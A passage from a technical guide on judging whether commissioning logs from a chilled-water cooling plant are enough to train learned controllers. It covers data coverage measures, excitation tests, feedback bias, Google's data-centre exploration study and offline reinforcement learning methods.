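With dozens of variables, almost every new point lies outside the hull. A point is outside if it is more extreme than every logged row in at least one direction, including directions that combine several variables. Each added variable creates many more such directions, so a new point is more likely to exceed the log in one of them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if the number of points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is smaller. As a rough guide, the formula gives about 1,100 rows for 30 variables, 26,000 for 40 and 671,000 for 50, which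 is more than six years of logging at five-minute intervals.

Real data behaves similarly. Balestriero and colleagues found that, with 10 features computed from standard image collections, 81–95% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, only 0–22% did, even though the training sets held at least 50,000 images. Image models still work well on such test images, so a prediction outside the hull is not necessarily bad. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the test becomes useless once the variables outnumber the observations. A controller that reads the past hour from ten sensors has 120 inputs, and the illustrative log has only 63 hours of ordinary running.

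The hull works better with a few variables chosen on physical grounds, such as load, wet-bulb temperature (which combines heat and humidity), flow and setpoint. Variables that can be calculated exactly from the others can be dropped without loss. For example, any two of supply temperature, return temperature and their difference determine the third, so only two are needed. If the hull is still too strict, it can be enlarged by a margin, as *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes. Automatic two-dimensional maps of the data are not a reliable substitute, because they can show points inside the hull that are actually outside it. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight mapping methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the maps placed many of them inside.

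*Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids the false bridge between clusters. For an expected condition x, it is

d(x) = min over i of √[ Σⱼ ((xⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / sⱼ)² ],

where sⱼ is a change in variable j that matters for control. Say that is 5 percentage points of load and 3 °C outdoors. An expected hour at 55% load and 12 °C, whose nearest logged row has 53% and 6 °C, is then at a distance of √(0.4² + 2²) = 2.0. To judge whether that is far, the engineer can measure the usual distance between a row and its nearest neighbour from a different day. Rows from the same day would make the log look denser than it is, because readings five minutes apart are nearly copies. Using the fifth-nearest row instead of the nearest prevents one freak reading from making a region look covered.

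Choosing the scales sⱼ takes judgement, and irrelevant variables can outweigh the relevant ones. *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that closeness is also only an indirect sign of usefulness. Its controller predicts directly from short pieces of recorded data. In simulations of a racing car, choosing the pieces by geometry worked best when the controller could keep only 30, but choosing them by their estimated effect on tracking cost worked better when it could keep 60 or 90.

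A third approach estimates the *density ratio*, the weight w = q/p from the error calculation for the illustrative plant. An engineer mixes logged rows with an equal number of rows from the expected year and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a row the probability c of coming from the expected year, then

w = c / (1 − c).

In the illustrative plant, a perfect classifier that could distinguish only the two regimes would give c = 0.88 for ordinary running (w = 7.6) and c = 0.05 for stress tests and idle time. This method handles many variables better than counting cells does. But it fails where the log is empty, because c approaches 1 there and the ratio depends mostly on how the engineer constrained the classifier. It can also exaggerate the difference between the expected year and the log, because the first comes from files and the second from noisy sensors, and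 a classifier can separate them by the noise alone. The comparison covers only states, because nobody yet knows which actions the policy will take.

### How much data the log amounts to

The weights also show how much of the log is useful for estimating averages in normal operation. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted rows that would give an average of the same precision:

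n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The illustrative log has 5,292 stress-test and idle rows with a weight of 0.057 and 756 ordinary rows with a weight of 7.6. The weights add up to 6,048 and their squares to about 43,700, so

n_eff = 6,048² / 43,700 ≈ 837.

The result is 14% of the log's apparent size. It is slightly above 756 because the stress-test and idle rows represent 5% of later running.

That calculation treats the rows as independent, but a plant changes little in five minutes. If readings stay correlated for about an hour, 12 rows carry roughly the information of one, and 837 shrinks to about 70. Logging every minute would multiply the rows by five and leave the 70 unchanged. (If the correlation between neighbouring rows is ρ and fades geometrically, the reduction factor is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which reaches 12 at ρ ≈ 0.85.)

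Even 70 is too high, because the formula ignores the missing warm days. But the formula also understates how much some models can learn from the data. A heat balance holds at every load, so a model with the right physical form can learn from stress tests that get almost no weight.

### What dataset scores have predicted

Researchers have tried to predict how good a policy a data set will yield from one or two summary numbers. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses two. State-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs, divided by the number in a reference data set of the same size. Trajectory quality is the average total reward, also scaled to a reference. In 6,750 training runs on six small simulated tasks, standard deep Q-learning needed high coverage. Imitating the logged actions worked well when quality was high, and methods that keep the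 policy close to the logged actions tolerated a low value of one or the other.

How much coverage is needed depends on the algorithm. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports that standard deep Q-learning improved substantially with broader coverage, even when the data already came from good behaviour. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for actions outside the data, gained little.

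Swazinna and colleagues ranked their data sets by the gap between the best and the average total reward, divided by the average. This score's rank correlation with the improvement that offline learning achieved was 0.91 on the industrial benchmark and 0.59 on the robot tasks. For unexplained action variation, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.39, and a combination of the two scores reached 0.75 and 0.85. However, the reward score could be misleading for a commissioning log, because stress tests run the plant badly on purpose. This lowers the average and widens the gap to the best hours, even if the conventional controller is just as good in those hours. A trip test also adds many distinct state-action pairs that normal operation will never need. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of scheduling, makes the related point that high coverage and quality do not establish that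 a data set has enough data around the states a good policy visits.

For buildings, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, examined both quality and quantity. They simulated a mixed-use building and a two-zone data centre, trained controllers with weather from four places and tested them with weather from a fifth. To vary the quality, they added random noise to a chosen share of a well-trained controller's actions. They scored each recorded stretch by its *regret ratio*,

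δ = (r_opt − r) / r_opt,

where r is the reward it earned and r_opt the estimated reward of a well-trained controller, so that 0 means no room for improvement.

Data with ratios near 0 did not produce the best controllers. CQL did best with noise on 5–20% of the steps in the data centre, depending on the strength of the noise, and on 30–50% in the mixed-use building. The noise added different actions in similar states, which let the algorithm compare them. Weather affected the ratio more than the noise did, so a mild week may score well whatever the controller does. The ratio is therefore a poor way to compare a winter log with a full year.

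The amount of data mattered less. Reducing it from a million recorded steps to 100,000 made no evident difference to control. This does not show that a 21-day log is enough, because 100,000 steps are almost two years of operation at the data centre's six decisions an hour, and the noisy controller visited much the same states as a good one. The illustrative log has 6,048 rows, mostly from states outside normal operation.

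Wang and colleagues also compared a broad data set, which held the full training history of an exploring controller, with a narrow one recorded from a finished controller with noise added on 10% of its steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms did well on the broad set but badly on the narrow one, while the offline methods worked on both. In the unfamiliar test weather, the best controllers for the mixed-use building used 12.1% less power than fixed rules and reduced temperature violations from 35% to 28%. In the data centre, violations fell from 30.9% to 2.4%, but power use rose by 5%. Those controllers were trained in the simulator, and CQL controllers trained on their recorded data gave similar results. The fixed rules ran without their night mode, which may have made them easier to beat.

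In *B2RL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2022) found a different pattern in a simulated five-zone building. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert controller scores 100, CQL scored above 99 in all six settings when trained on the expert's data. It scored between 37 and 82 with data from a half-trained controller, and between −97 and 94 with random data. The two studies are compatible if a little variation around good control helps and a lot of bad control hurts. But imitation scored only between −102 and 28 on the expert data, contrary to the result on the small simulated tasks. A dataset score is therefore a weak guide unless researchers have tested it with the same algorithm on a similar plant.

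Prediction error can be a better guide if it is measured while the model is being used for control. Raisch and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between control cost and a model's error while the optimiser was controlling the heating. Outside a simulator, though, nobody can measure that error until the controller runs.

### From the table to a decision

There appears to be no universally accepted minimum for how many rows or independent hours a cell needs. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls even the choice of measures an open question. An engineer can set a minimum for one plant by training on more and more days from a cell and measuring the error on a day left out of training. If the error is still falling once all the available days have been used, the cell needs more data.

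The audit of the illustrative plant might look like this. The numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Weather, load and equipment | Share of expected year | Rows in log | Variation in actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, 50–65% load | 25% | 504 | Two setpoints at the same loads | Train |
| Cold, 35–50% load | 22.5% | 252 | One setpoint | Collect more |
| Mild, 35–65% load | 27.5% | 0 | None | Rely on physics |
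| Warm, 35–65% load | 20% | 0 | None | Keep the policy out |
| 85–100% load, pumps free | 1% | 0 | None | Keep the policy out |
| Cold, 85–100% load, pumps throttled | 1% | 4,536 | Several flows at the same load | Train |
| Idle | 3% | 756 | None | Keep the policy out |

The log has no rows for operating conditions expected to make up 48.5% of the year. The cells marked "train" cover 26% of the year, and the larger of them has 42 hours of data. At 35–50% load, more hours under the same rule would add rows but no information about other setpoints, so the engineers need tests that vary the setpoint. The throttled rows stay in the training data with a small weight. Near full load with free pumps, the policy could improve operation very little, even with good data.

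In mild weather, the heat balance and the manufacturer's chiller curves can stand in for missing data, as long as someone checks them against the existing rows. The check is necessary because a physics model can be inaccurate even where data exists. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), the learned models got worse outside their training range, as expected, but the physics model was poor both inside and outside that range. On warm days the cooling towers work closer to their limit, and a wrong prediction could leave the supply water too warm. The conventional controller should therefore run the plant in that cell, and the rows it records there will go into the next audit.

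## Adding tests that show what the controls do

If engineers are still on site, they need only a day or two to close some of the gaps that an audit finds. In the illustrative plant, a short series of tests could supply the setpoint variation that the log lacks at 35–50% load in cold weather.

Owners should write these tests into the commissioning contract, because it is expensive to bring back heaters and technicians and regain access to the controls later. The best time to run the tests is before the first users move in but after the engineers have repaired the faults and tuned the loops, so that the data describe the plant as it will run.

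### How much variation is enough

Control engineers have a formal test for excitation. A signal u is *persistently exciting* of order L if no fixed weighting of L consecutive values always adds up to zero. In symbols, the equation

c₁·u(t) + c₂·u(t+1) + … + c_L·u(t+L−1) = 0

holds throughout the record only if all the weights c are zero. (The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues states the same condition as the rank of a matrix.) A constant pump speed fails at order 2, because the difference between neighbouring values is always zero. With several inputs the weighting covers all of them, so two controls that always move in proportion fail even at order 1. Failing matters because an engineer could add any multiple of such a weighting to the model without changing a single prediction on the log.

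A more detailed model needs a higher order. *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* (2016) gives an order of 6 for the temperature of a room with one neighbouring room. According to *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019), a signal with m inputs needs at least (m + 1)L − 1 samples to reach order L. For order 6, that is 11 samples with one input and 17 with two. At five-minute intervals, 17 samples take less than an hour and a half. But this minimum is for a linear plant without noise, and a real test needs far more samples.

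The samples can come from more than one test. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) proves that several short tests can satisfy the condition together even when none does so alone. This is useful on a building site where other contractors keep interrupting the tests, provided nobody retunes a control loop between them.

### Steps, random switching and small changes

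A single step can pass the formal test because the stretches of record that straddle it all differ, but they all describe one event. If the sun comes out just as an engineer slows a pump, no one can separate the two effects using the log. A step is still a good way to measure how long the plant takes to settle, or to find out whether a valve does anything.

A *pseudo-random binary signal* switches a control between two levels at irregular times that a program sets in advance. Each level recurs under many conditions, so the effects of chance events tend to average out, and the mix of short and long intervals shows both fast and slow responses. However, detecting a curved response takes at least three levels. For example, a pump's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so at 60% speed it draws about 22% of full power. A straight line between 60% and full speed would give 61% of full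 power at 80% speed, but the cube law gives 51%.

Small variations around ordinary setpoints carry the least risk and produce data from the states where the policy will operate, but their effect may be too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose engineers hold the settings fixed for a period and average the power over each hold. Suppose also that these averages vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 4 kW, and that each degree of supply temperature changes the power by 3 kW. If the engineers compare n holds, half at each of two setpoints, the standard error of the difference is 2 × 4/√n kW. Reducing this to a third of the effect takes 64 holds if the setpoints are one degree apart, but only eight if they are three degrees apart.

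Large disturbances therefore require large test signals. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes tests in the 1990s at an Australian sugar mill, where changes in the cane upset the measurements for 5 to 15 minutes at a time. The engineers used random signals of 30% of full scale for the mill's speed and 20% for the flap that feeds it.

A program can also choose each setting during the test, based on what the model has yet to learn. Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design*, compared 14 such methods with random inputs in a simulated room. When the program had two starting data points and could change the inputs only slightly at each step, the best method's temperature error after 12 hours was 2.5 °C, compared with 5.5 °C for random inputs. With ten starting points and larger steps, the advantage almost disappeared, and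 for neural networks the random inputs had the lowest error at the end of the day. They did not repeat the trials, so small differences may be due to chance. Such a method might help a team that can make only gentle changes, but a team with free use of the plant for a day can rely on a simple plan.

### How feedback hides an effect

The log can give a completely wrong answer if a control loop was choosing the actions. Let y be the air temperature's distance above its setpoint in kelvins, and u the extra opening of a cooling valve in percentage points. Each point of opening cools the air by 0.1 K, while a disturbance d, such as sunshine, warms it:

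y = d − 0.1u.

The loop opens the valve by 5 points per kelvin, and the engineers may add a random test signal r:

u = 5y + r.

(Real plants respond with a delay, which this example ignores.) Without the test signal, every row of the log satisfies y = 0.2u. A program that fits a line to these rows will conclude that opening the cooling valve warms the air. It has found the loop's own rule, and more data of this kind will only confirm the mistake. If d has a standard deviation of 1 K, a long record gives these estimates:

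| Standard deviation of the test signal | Estimated effect of one point of opening |
|---|---|
| None | +0.20 K |
| 5 points | +0.05 K |
| 10 points | −0.04 K |
| 20 points | −0.08 K |
| 30 points | −0.09 K |
| True effect | −0.10 K |

The error arises because feedback makes the input depend on the disturbances, as *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) explains. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a study of power grids, finds that the error tends to be small if feedback contributes little to the input's variation. Engineers can achieve this by using a large test signal or switching the loop off during the test.

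There is an easier remedy if the log has a separate column for r. In a long record, dividing the covariance of y and r by the covariance of u and r gives −0.1 K, whatever the size of the test signal, because nothing in the plant influenced r. Owners should therefore ask for that column.

Data collected under feedback can still be usable. In a simulated building, *Simultaneous identification of linear building dynamic model and disturbance using sparsity-promoting optimization* (2017) reports similar accuracy with the loop open and closed. The estimate for sunshine was the least accurate in both cases, probably because sunshine varied less than the other inputs.

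For years, feedback at the sugar mill had supported the false belief that moving the flap directly changed the mill's torque. One loop used the flap to control torque, on the assumption that less cane meant less torque. Yet tests with the loops running repeatedly produced models in which the flap had almost no effect on torque. To convince the engineers, the team switched off the feedback for about eight minutes and moved the flap in a single step. The torque hardly changed, while cane piled up in the feed chute. In Bitmead's reconstruction, the old system had worked indirectly. A rising chute level sped up the mill, the higher speed lowered the torque, and the torque loop then opened the flap.

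The team also needed more than one round of tests, because a model fitted to data recorded under the old, slow loops led to a disappointing controller. They ran a second experiment with a faster controller in place, and the mill adopted a version based on the resulting model.

### A 24-hour programme

For a cooling plant, the aim is to try the same actions at every load. *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2017) uses this design for a simulated industrial system. It holds an outside condition at each of ten values in turn and applies 1,000 random actions at each.

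A real plant responds too slowly for that many trials, but three loads, three pump speeds and two supply temperatures make only 18 combinations. If the water loop has a time constant of 20 minutes, holding each combination for four time constants, or 80 minutes, takes 24 hours in total. A simple process completes 98% of its response in four time constants. Halving the holds would shorten the programme to 12 hours, but the process would complete only 86% of each response.

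| Hours | Load | Pump speed and supply temperature, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 60% | 80% / 10 °C, 60% / 7 °C, 100% / 7 °C, 60% / 10 °C, 100% / 10 °C, 80% / 7 °C |
| 8–16 | 40% | 100% / 7 °C, 80% / 7 °C, 60% / 10 °C, 80% / 10 °C, 60% / 7 °C, 100% / 10 °C |
| 16–24 | 90% | 60% / 10 °C, 100% / 10 °C, 80% / 7 °C, 100% / 7 °C, 80% / 10 °C, 60% / 7 °C |

The load changes only twice, which reduces the work of moving load banks and limits chiller starts. Within each eight-hour block the order is random, so the pumps do not always run fast during the warmest hours. Load is still linked to the time of day, but this matters less because the policy does not choose the load. A second day with the blocks in a different order would largely remove that link too.

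High load always came with throttled pumps in the original log, but the programme runs every pump speed equally often at every load, so the two are uncorrelated. Even a single hold at 500 kW of load and 48 kg/s of flow would rule out at least one of the two models that fitted the illustrative plant's readings equally well, one based on load and the other on flow.

Some combinations may be unsafe. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (2025) gives the example of a small condenser water flow at high load, which leaves the plant unable to reject the buildings' heat. If the engineers leave out the slowest pump speed at 90% load, the correlation between load and speed rises from zero to 0.25 and the condition number from 1 to 1.3. Both are still low, so leaving out the unsafe combination does little harm to the data.

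The tests should vary whatever the policy will later set. If that is a pressure setpoint for the pumps, the engineers should vary the setpoint and leave the control loop that tracks it running. Interlocks should stay active throughout. Logging every minute is worthwhile because five-minute entries record only about four points of the response in the first time constant. At five-minute intervals, the test programme adds 288 rows, less than 5% of the enlarged log, so they may need extra weight in training.

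### Google's three hours of exploration

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known field test of deliberate exploration in a cooling system, which involved a controller for one of Google's large server floors. Dozens of air handlers cooled the floor, each with a fan and a water valve. A separate PID controller ran each air handler, and higher-level software balanced the load among them.

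The researchers wanted a model of how every fan and valve affected air temperature and pressure nearby. It was linear and worked in steps of 30 seconds:

x(t) = Σ Aₖ·x(t−k) + Σ Bₖ·u(t−k) + C·d(t−1), with k from 1 to 5.

Here x contains the temperatures and pressures, u the fan speeds and valve openings, and d the servers' power use and the temperature of the entering water. In the model, each location depended only on nearby equipment, and locations with the same layout shared parameters, so the model needed less data.

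To collect the data, a program moved each fan and valve in a random walk. At every step it added a random change, limited in size to protect the hardware from wear, and cut off the result at the ends of a safe range. This range came from records of past operation. For a site without such records, such as a new plant, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and gradually widening it. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, asked whether anyone had also monitored temperatures at critical points during the exploration. The paper describes only the limits on range and step size.

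The finished controller used model predictive control to keep temperature and pressure near their targets at low cost, replanning every 30 seconds. It assumed constant server load and water temperature over the planning period.

The main experiment compared three models, each of which controlled the floor for about a day. The first learned from three hours of random exploration. The second learned from a week of logs under the PID controllers, which was 56 times as much data. The third learned from three hours in which the controller always applied the best action according to its latest model. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in the units of the controller's objective, for times and places where temperature and pressure were close to target.

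| Entering water | Server load | Random exploration | PID logs | Controller's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | All | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

In the PID logs, feedback held the outgoing air at a fixed offset above the entering water, so the model could learn that offset instead of the valve's effect. Data from the controller's own actions covered a wider range than the PID logs, but training on it produced the most expensive controller. The reviewer pointed out that the entering water was warmer during that run, but the cost gap remains within each band of water temperature.

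The advantage over the PID logs is less certain. Over all the data, including times when conditions were off target, the average costs were almost the same, at 115.9 for exploration and 116.6 for the logs, though the PID-log model held the targets less closely. Three hours of exploration were therefore at least as useful as a week of routine records.

Lazic and colleagues also compared a day under the exploration-based controller with a week under the original PID controllers, using the same type of temperature target. The average cost was 116.7 for the new controller and 142.2 for the old ones, but the old ones were cheaper when the water was cool and server load was low (95.3 against 106.4). The new controller saved 6% in money, and about 9% when it regulated the air in front of the servers directly. They note that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

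The main limitation for a commissioning team is that the exploration took place on a working server floor, with loads and water temperatures much like those in the later trials. The study supports short, deliberate tests in ordinary conditions, but it does not show that a model learned near full load in winter would work at part load in summer.

Later researchers built on parts of the approach. Lazic and colleagues had suggested combining several linear models for different conditions. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) does something similar by dividing a data centre's workload into eight regions. Its average error in approximating a more detailed power model was 425 W, compared with 6,050 W for a single linear model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) trained its policy on models fitted to test-bed data instead of on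 a live plant, because exploration could overheat servers and shut them down. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, researchers still rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves. The comparison of training data at Google is valuable partly because it measured the cost of control.

### Time, wear and risk

A day of tests can delay handover by a day, and in practice probably by more, since holds fail and equipment trips. With a design load of 1,000 kW and the programme's average load of 63%, the heaters also use about 15,000 kWh over 24 hours, not counting the cooling plant's own consumption. If the contract already includes load banks, the extra cost is mostly electricity and staff time.

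The tests should cause only modest wear, because the programme changes the settings 17 times, whereas Google's random walk made 360 small moves per control in three hours. Starting chillers needs more care than changing pump speeds, so the engineers should avoid testing at the load where a second chiller switches on and off.

The risk grows once people or servers depend on the plant. *Building Model Identification during Regular Operation* (2016) reports tests that researchers ran in an occupied building at weekends, when they were allowed to exceed the comfort limits. Every two hours they gave one of six zones maximum airflow and its neighbours the minimum, so that the zones' temperatures would not rise and fall together. *Self-Excitation* (2015) proposes software that automatically selects such experiments within limits on energy use and comfort. Servers in a data hall also run at weekends,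 which is a strong reason to test the hall before they are installed.

### Weeks of testing cannot buy a summer

The test programme still leaves the log without data from warm weather. In the illustrative plant, the tests would add varied actions at part load in cold weather, but the mild and warm cells of the audit table would remain empty however long the engineers tested in January.

The engineers can partly reproduce summer conditions in winter by slowing the cooling-tower fans. This warms the condenser water, so they can record how the chillers respond to it. The test doesn't show how the towers perform in hot, humid air.

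For conditions the tests can't cover, the owner needs another source of information. A physics-based model can predict some effects in new weather, and a similar plant can provide summer data if its equipment and controls are close enough. A return visit in July could repeat the 24-hour programme, ideally under the original contract. Until one of these is available, the policy should run only in the range that the data support. Careful exploration after handover can widen that range.

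## Choosing a training method for short and skewed data

Even with a day of extra tests, the illustrative log is short, covers only cold weather and consists mostly of throttled running. No training method can recover the missing information. Each method fills the gaps with an assumption, which the engineer accepts by choosing that method.

| Approach | Assumption about missing data | Likely result with a log full of stress tests |
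|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The logged actions were good enough to copy | The policy throttles the pumps |
| Offline reinforcement learning near the logged actions | Unrecorded actions are not worth the risk | The policy picks the best of the test settings |
| Learned model with an uncertainty penalty | The uncertainty estimate is high wherever the model is wrong | The test settings look safest |
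| Predictive control over a learned model, no penalty | The model is right wherever the optimiser goes | The optimiser exploits errors at part load |
| Heat and mass balances | The same equations and parameters hold in new conditions | The tests help to fit the parameters, mostly near full load |
| Pretraining in a simulator | The real plant resembles the simulated ones | The log calibrates the simulator for winter only |

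### Copying the log or staying close to it

The usual form of imitation, *behaviour cloning*, treats the logged actions as correct answers and fits a policy to them:

minimise over π: −E[ log π(a | s) ].

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the rows of the log. The formula does not include the reward. A policy cloned from the illustrative log would throttle the pumps whenever the load is high, because the test engineers did.

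Tests on a simulated polymerisation reactor show how much this can worsen control. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) generated data with 100 PI controllers, which are PID controllers without the rate-of-change term. They tuned the controllers randomly, so some were much too slow. Each controller took the reactor through a start-up and two changes of product grade, which gave 20,000 rows per task. In the scores below, 0 is the worst recorded run of a task and 100 is the best.

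| Controller | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning with action correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning with action correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

On the upward grade change, the clone did far worse than the average of the data it had copied. Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the slow controllers that dominated the recordings. This is probably the closest published evidence on what happens when a policy imitates bad settings, although a slow controller still steers the plant toward its target and a throttling test does not.

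Offline reinforcement learning does use the reward, but most of its methods also hold the policy near the logged actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does so indirectly, through its lower estimates for other actions. TD3+BC, which adds a behaviour-cloning term to the standard algorithm TD3, does it openly:

maximise over π: E[ α · Q(s, π(s)) / Q̄ − (π(s) − a)² ].

Q(s, π(s)) is the estimated future reward of the policy's own action. Q̄, the average absolute value of Q, keeps the first term at a similar size from plant to plant. The second term is the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action a. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried values from 2.5 to 10 for a related objective.

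The second term causes a problem with a stress-test log. Suppose flow runs from 0 to 1, the engineers throttled it to 0.3, and a sensible setting is 0.7. The squared distance between the two settings is 0.16, so moving from 0.3 to 0.7 improves the objective only if it raises Q by more than 6.4% of its average size at α = 2.5, or 1.6% at α = 10. The term is meant to keep the policy away from actions with unknown results, but here it also keeps the policy close to settings the engineers chose in order to strain the plant.

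*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) avoids unrecorded actions altogether during training. Besides Q, it learns V(s), the value of being in state s, by minimising

E[ |τ − 1(Q < V)| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ],

where 1(Q < V) equals 1 if Q(s, a) is below V(s) and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, the value in the reactor study, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high. Suppose two settings occurred equally often in the same state and had values of 80 and 100. V would then be 98, not the average of 90, so it lies close to the value of the best action that somebody tried. IQL trains Q towards r + γ · V(s′), which removes the maximum over untried actions and the overestimates that come with it.

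The last step of IQL is behaviour cloning with weights:

maximise over π: E[ exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s) ].

The difference Q − V is the action's *advantage*, and β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0, the method reduces to behavioural cloning. At β = 0.1, the setting worth 100 gets 7.4 times the weight of the setting worth 80.

This worked very well on the reactor, where IQL scored 88 or more on all three tasks with the same data on which the clone performed badly. But that data came from 100 controllers that had all driven the reactor through the same transitions, so IQL could compare good and bad actions in similar states. In the illustrative log, every flow recorded near full load was throttled, so IQL has no unthrottled flow to compare them with and can only find the least harmful of them.

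TD3+BC has a fairly simple fix, though nobody appears to have tested it on commissioning data. Engineers know the conventional controller's rules, so they can calculate what it would have done in each logged state and use that action instead of a in the squared term. This keeps the policy near sensible settings. However, Q is less reliable for those settings because fewer rows contain them, so the audit has to show that the log covers them at all.

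### Weighting and deleting rows

Engineers can also use *regime weighting*, which multiplies each row's training error by the ratio w = q/p from the validation example, so that the average training error reflects the mix of regimes in the expected year. In the illustrative log, each ordinary row then counts 133 times as much as a stress-test or idle row.

That ratio makes the result fragile, because one ordinary hour with a faulty sensor would influence the model as much as 133 hours of stress tests. The effective sample size also falls to 837 rows. A milder version uses the square root of w, which puts 62% of the total weight on ordinary running, compared with 12.5% in the unweighted log and 95% with full weights. This raises the effective sample size to about 1,850. The model then fits the wrong mixture of conditions, but with less noise, and neither version helps with warm days.

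Deleting the test segments is the crudest option, but it is sometimes right. Rows should be deleted if they contain a typed-in outdoor temperature that nobody can correct, or if they come from a fault that technicians have since repaired. But deleting all the stress tests leaves 63 hours of ordinary running with one or two setpoints, and removes most of the log's information about the effects of flow. It also leaves gaps in the record. The program must not treat the rows on either side of a gap as consecutive, or the model will learn that the plant can jump between conditions in five minutes.

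Different parts of the training can often make better use of the same rows by treating them differently. A dynamics model can learn from a throttling test, because the same physics governs the water during the test as at any other time, but a policy should not copy the flow the engineer chose for the test. Fitting the model on all the valid rows, but leaving the stress tests out of any imitation term, preserves most of the information and removes most of the bad examples the policy would otherwise imitate.

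Advantage weighting, as in IQL, needs no labels, which helps when the test records are poor. But advantage is relative to the other actions in the same state. If the log holds only throttled flow at some load, throttled flow has an advantage near zero and a weight near one there, so the policy copies it. The method can also credit an action for a chance event. For example, if the load drops just after a setpoint change, the low power that follows may count in favour of the new setpoint. A large β makes this worse because a few such rows can then dominate the policy.

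### Penalising uncertainty

Model-based methods can consider actions that nobody tried, so they need some way to tell a sound prediction from a guess. An *ensemble* provides one. Engineers train several models on the same task, each from a different random start and on a different selection of days, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Five models that predict 49, 67, 70, 73 and 91 kW for a setting have a mean of 70 kW and a standard deviation of 15 kW. *Pessimism* means penalising actions whose outcome the data leaves uncertain:

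choose the action a that minimises c(s, a) + λ · u(s, a),

where c is the predicted cost, u is the uncertainty and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts.

MOPO and MOReL apply this idea while training a policy inside a learned dynamics model. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward at every simulated step. MOReL ends the simulated run with a heavy penalty when the models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold.

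The choice of λ matters a lot with stress-test data. Suppose the controller can choose between three settings on a cold afternoon with a high load. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttled, as in the tests | 90 | 2 | 90 | 92 | **110** |
| Efficient, never tried | 70 | 15 | **70** | 85 | 220 |
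| Conventional | 78 | 4 | 78 | **82** | 118 |

Without a penalty, the controller risks the untried setting. At λ = 1 it picks the conventional one, as it would for any λ between about 0.73 and 6. At λ = 10 it throttles the pumps, although the predicted cost is 12 units higher than for the conventional setting, a difference of three times the conventional setting's uncertainty. An operator who raises λ this far for safety therefore gets the setting with the highest predicted cost of the three.

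The penalty measures how familiar a setting is, and stress tests make bad settings familiar. More weeks of throttling would lower the 2 further and leave the 15 unchanged. Engineers should therefore check their choice of λ on data from ordinary running that they held back from training. If the errors are normally distributed and u is their true standard deviation, the actual cost stays below c + λ · u in 95% of cases at λ = 1.6, so a much larger value needs a reason.

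Ensembles can also underestimate their uncertainty. The models share the same gaps in the data and usually the same structure, so they may agree on a wrong answer. In the load and flow example, two formulas fitted the readings equally well, and an ensemble would reveal the ambiguity only if some of its models happened to fit one formula and some the other. If the five models had put the uncertainty of the untried setting at 5 instead of 15, that setting would score 75 at λ = 1, the highest score.

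Disagreement is not the only possible measure of unfamiliarity. In HOFLON, the method for start-ups and grade changes, Durkin and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each pair of state and action into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar pairs well and strange ones badly. At each step, an optimiser looks for the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ₁ · φ(s, a) − λ₂ · ‖a − a_prev‖².

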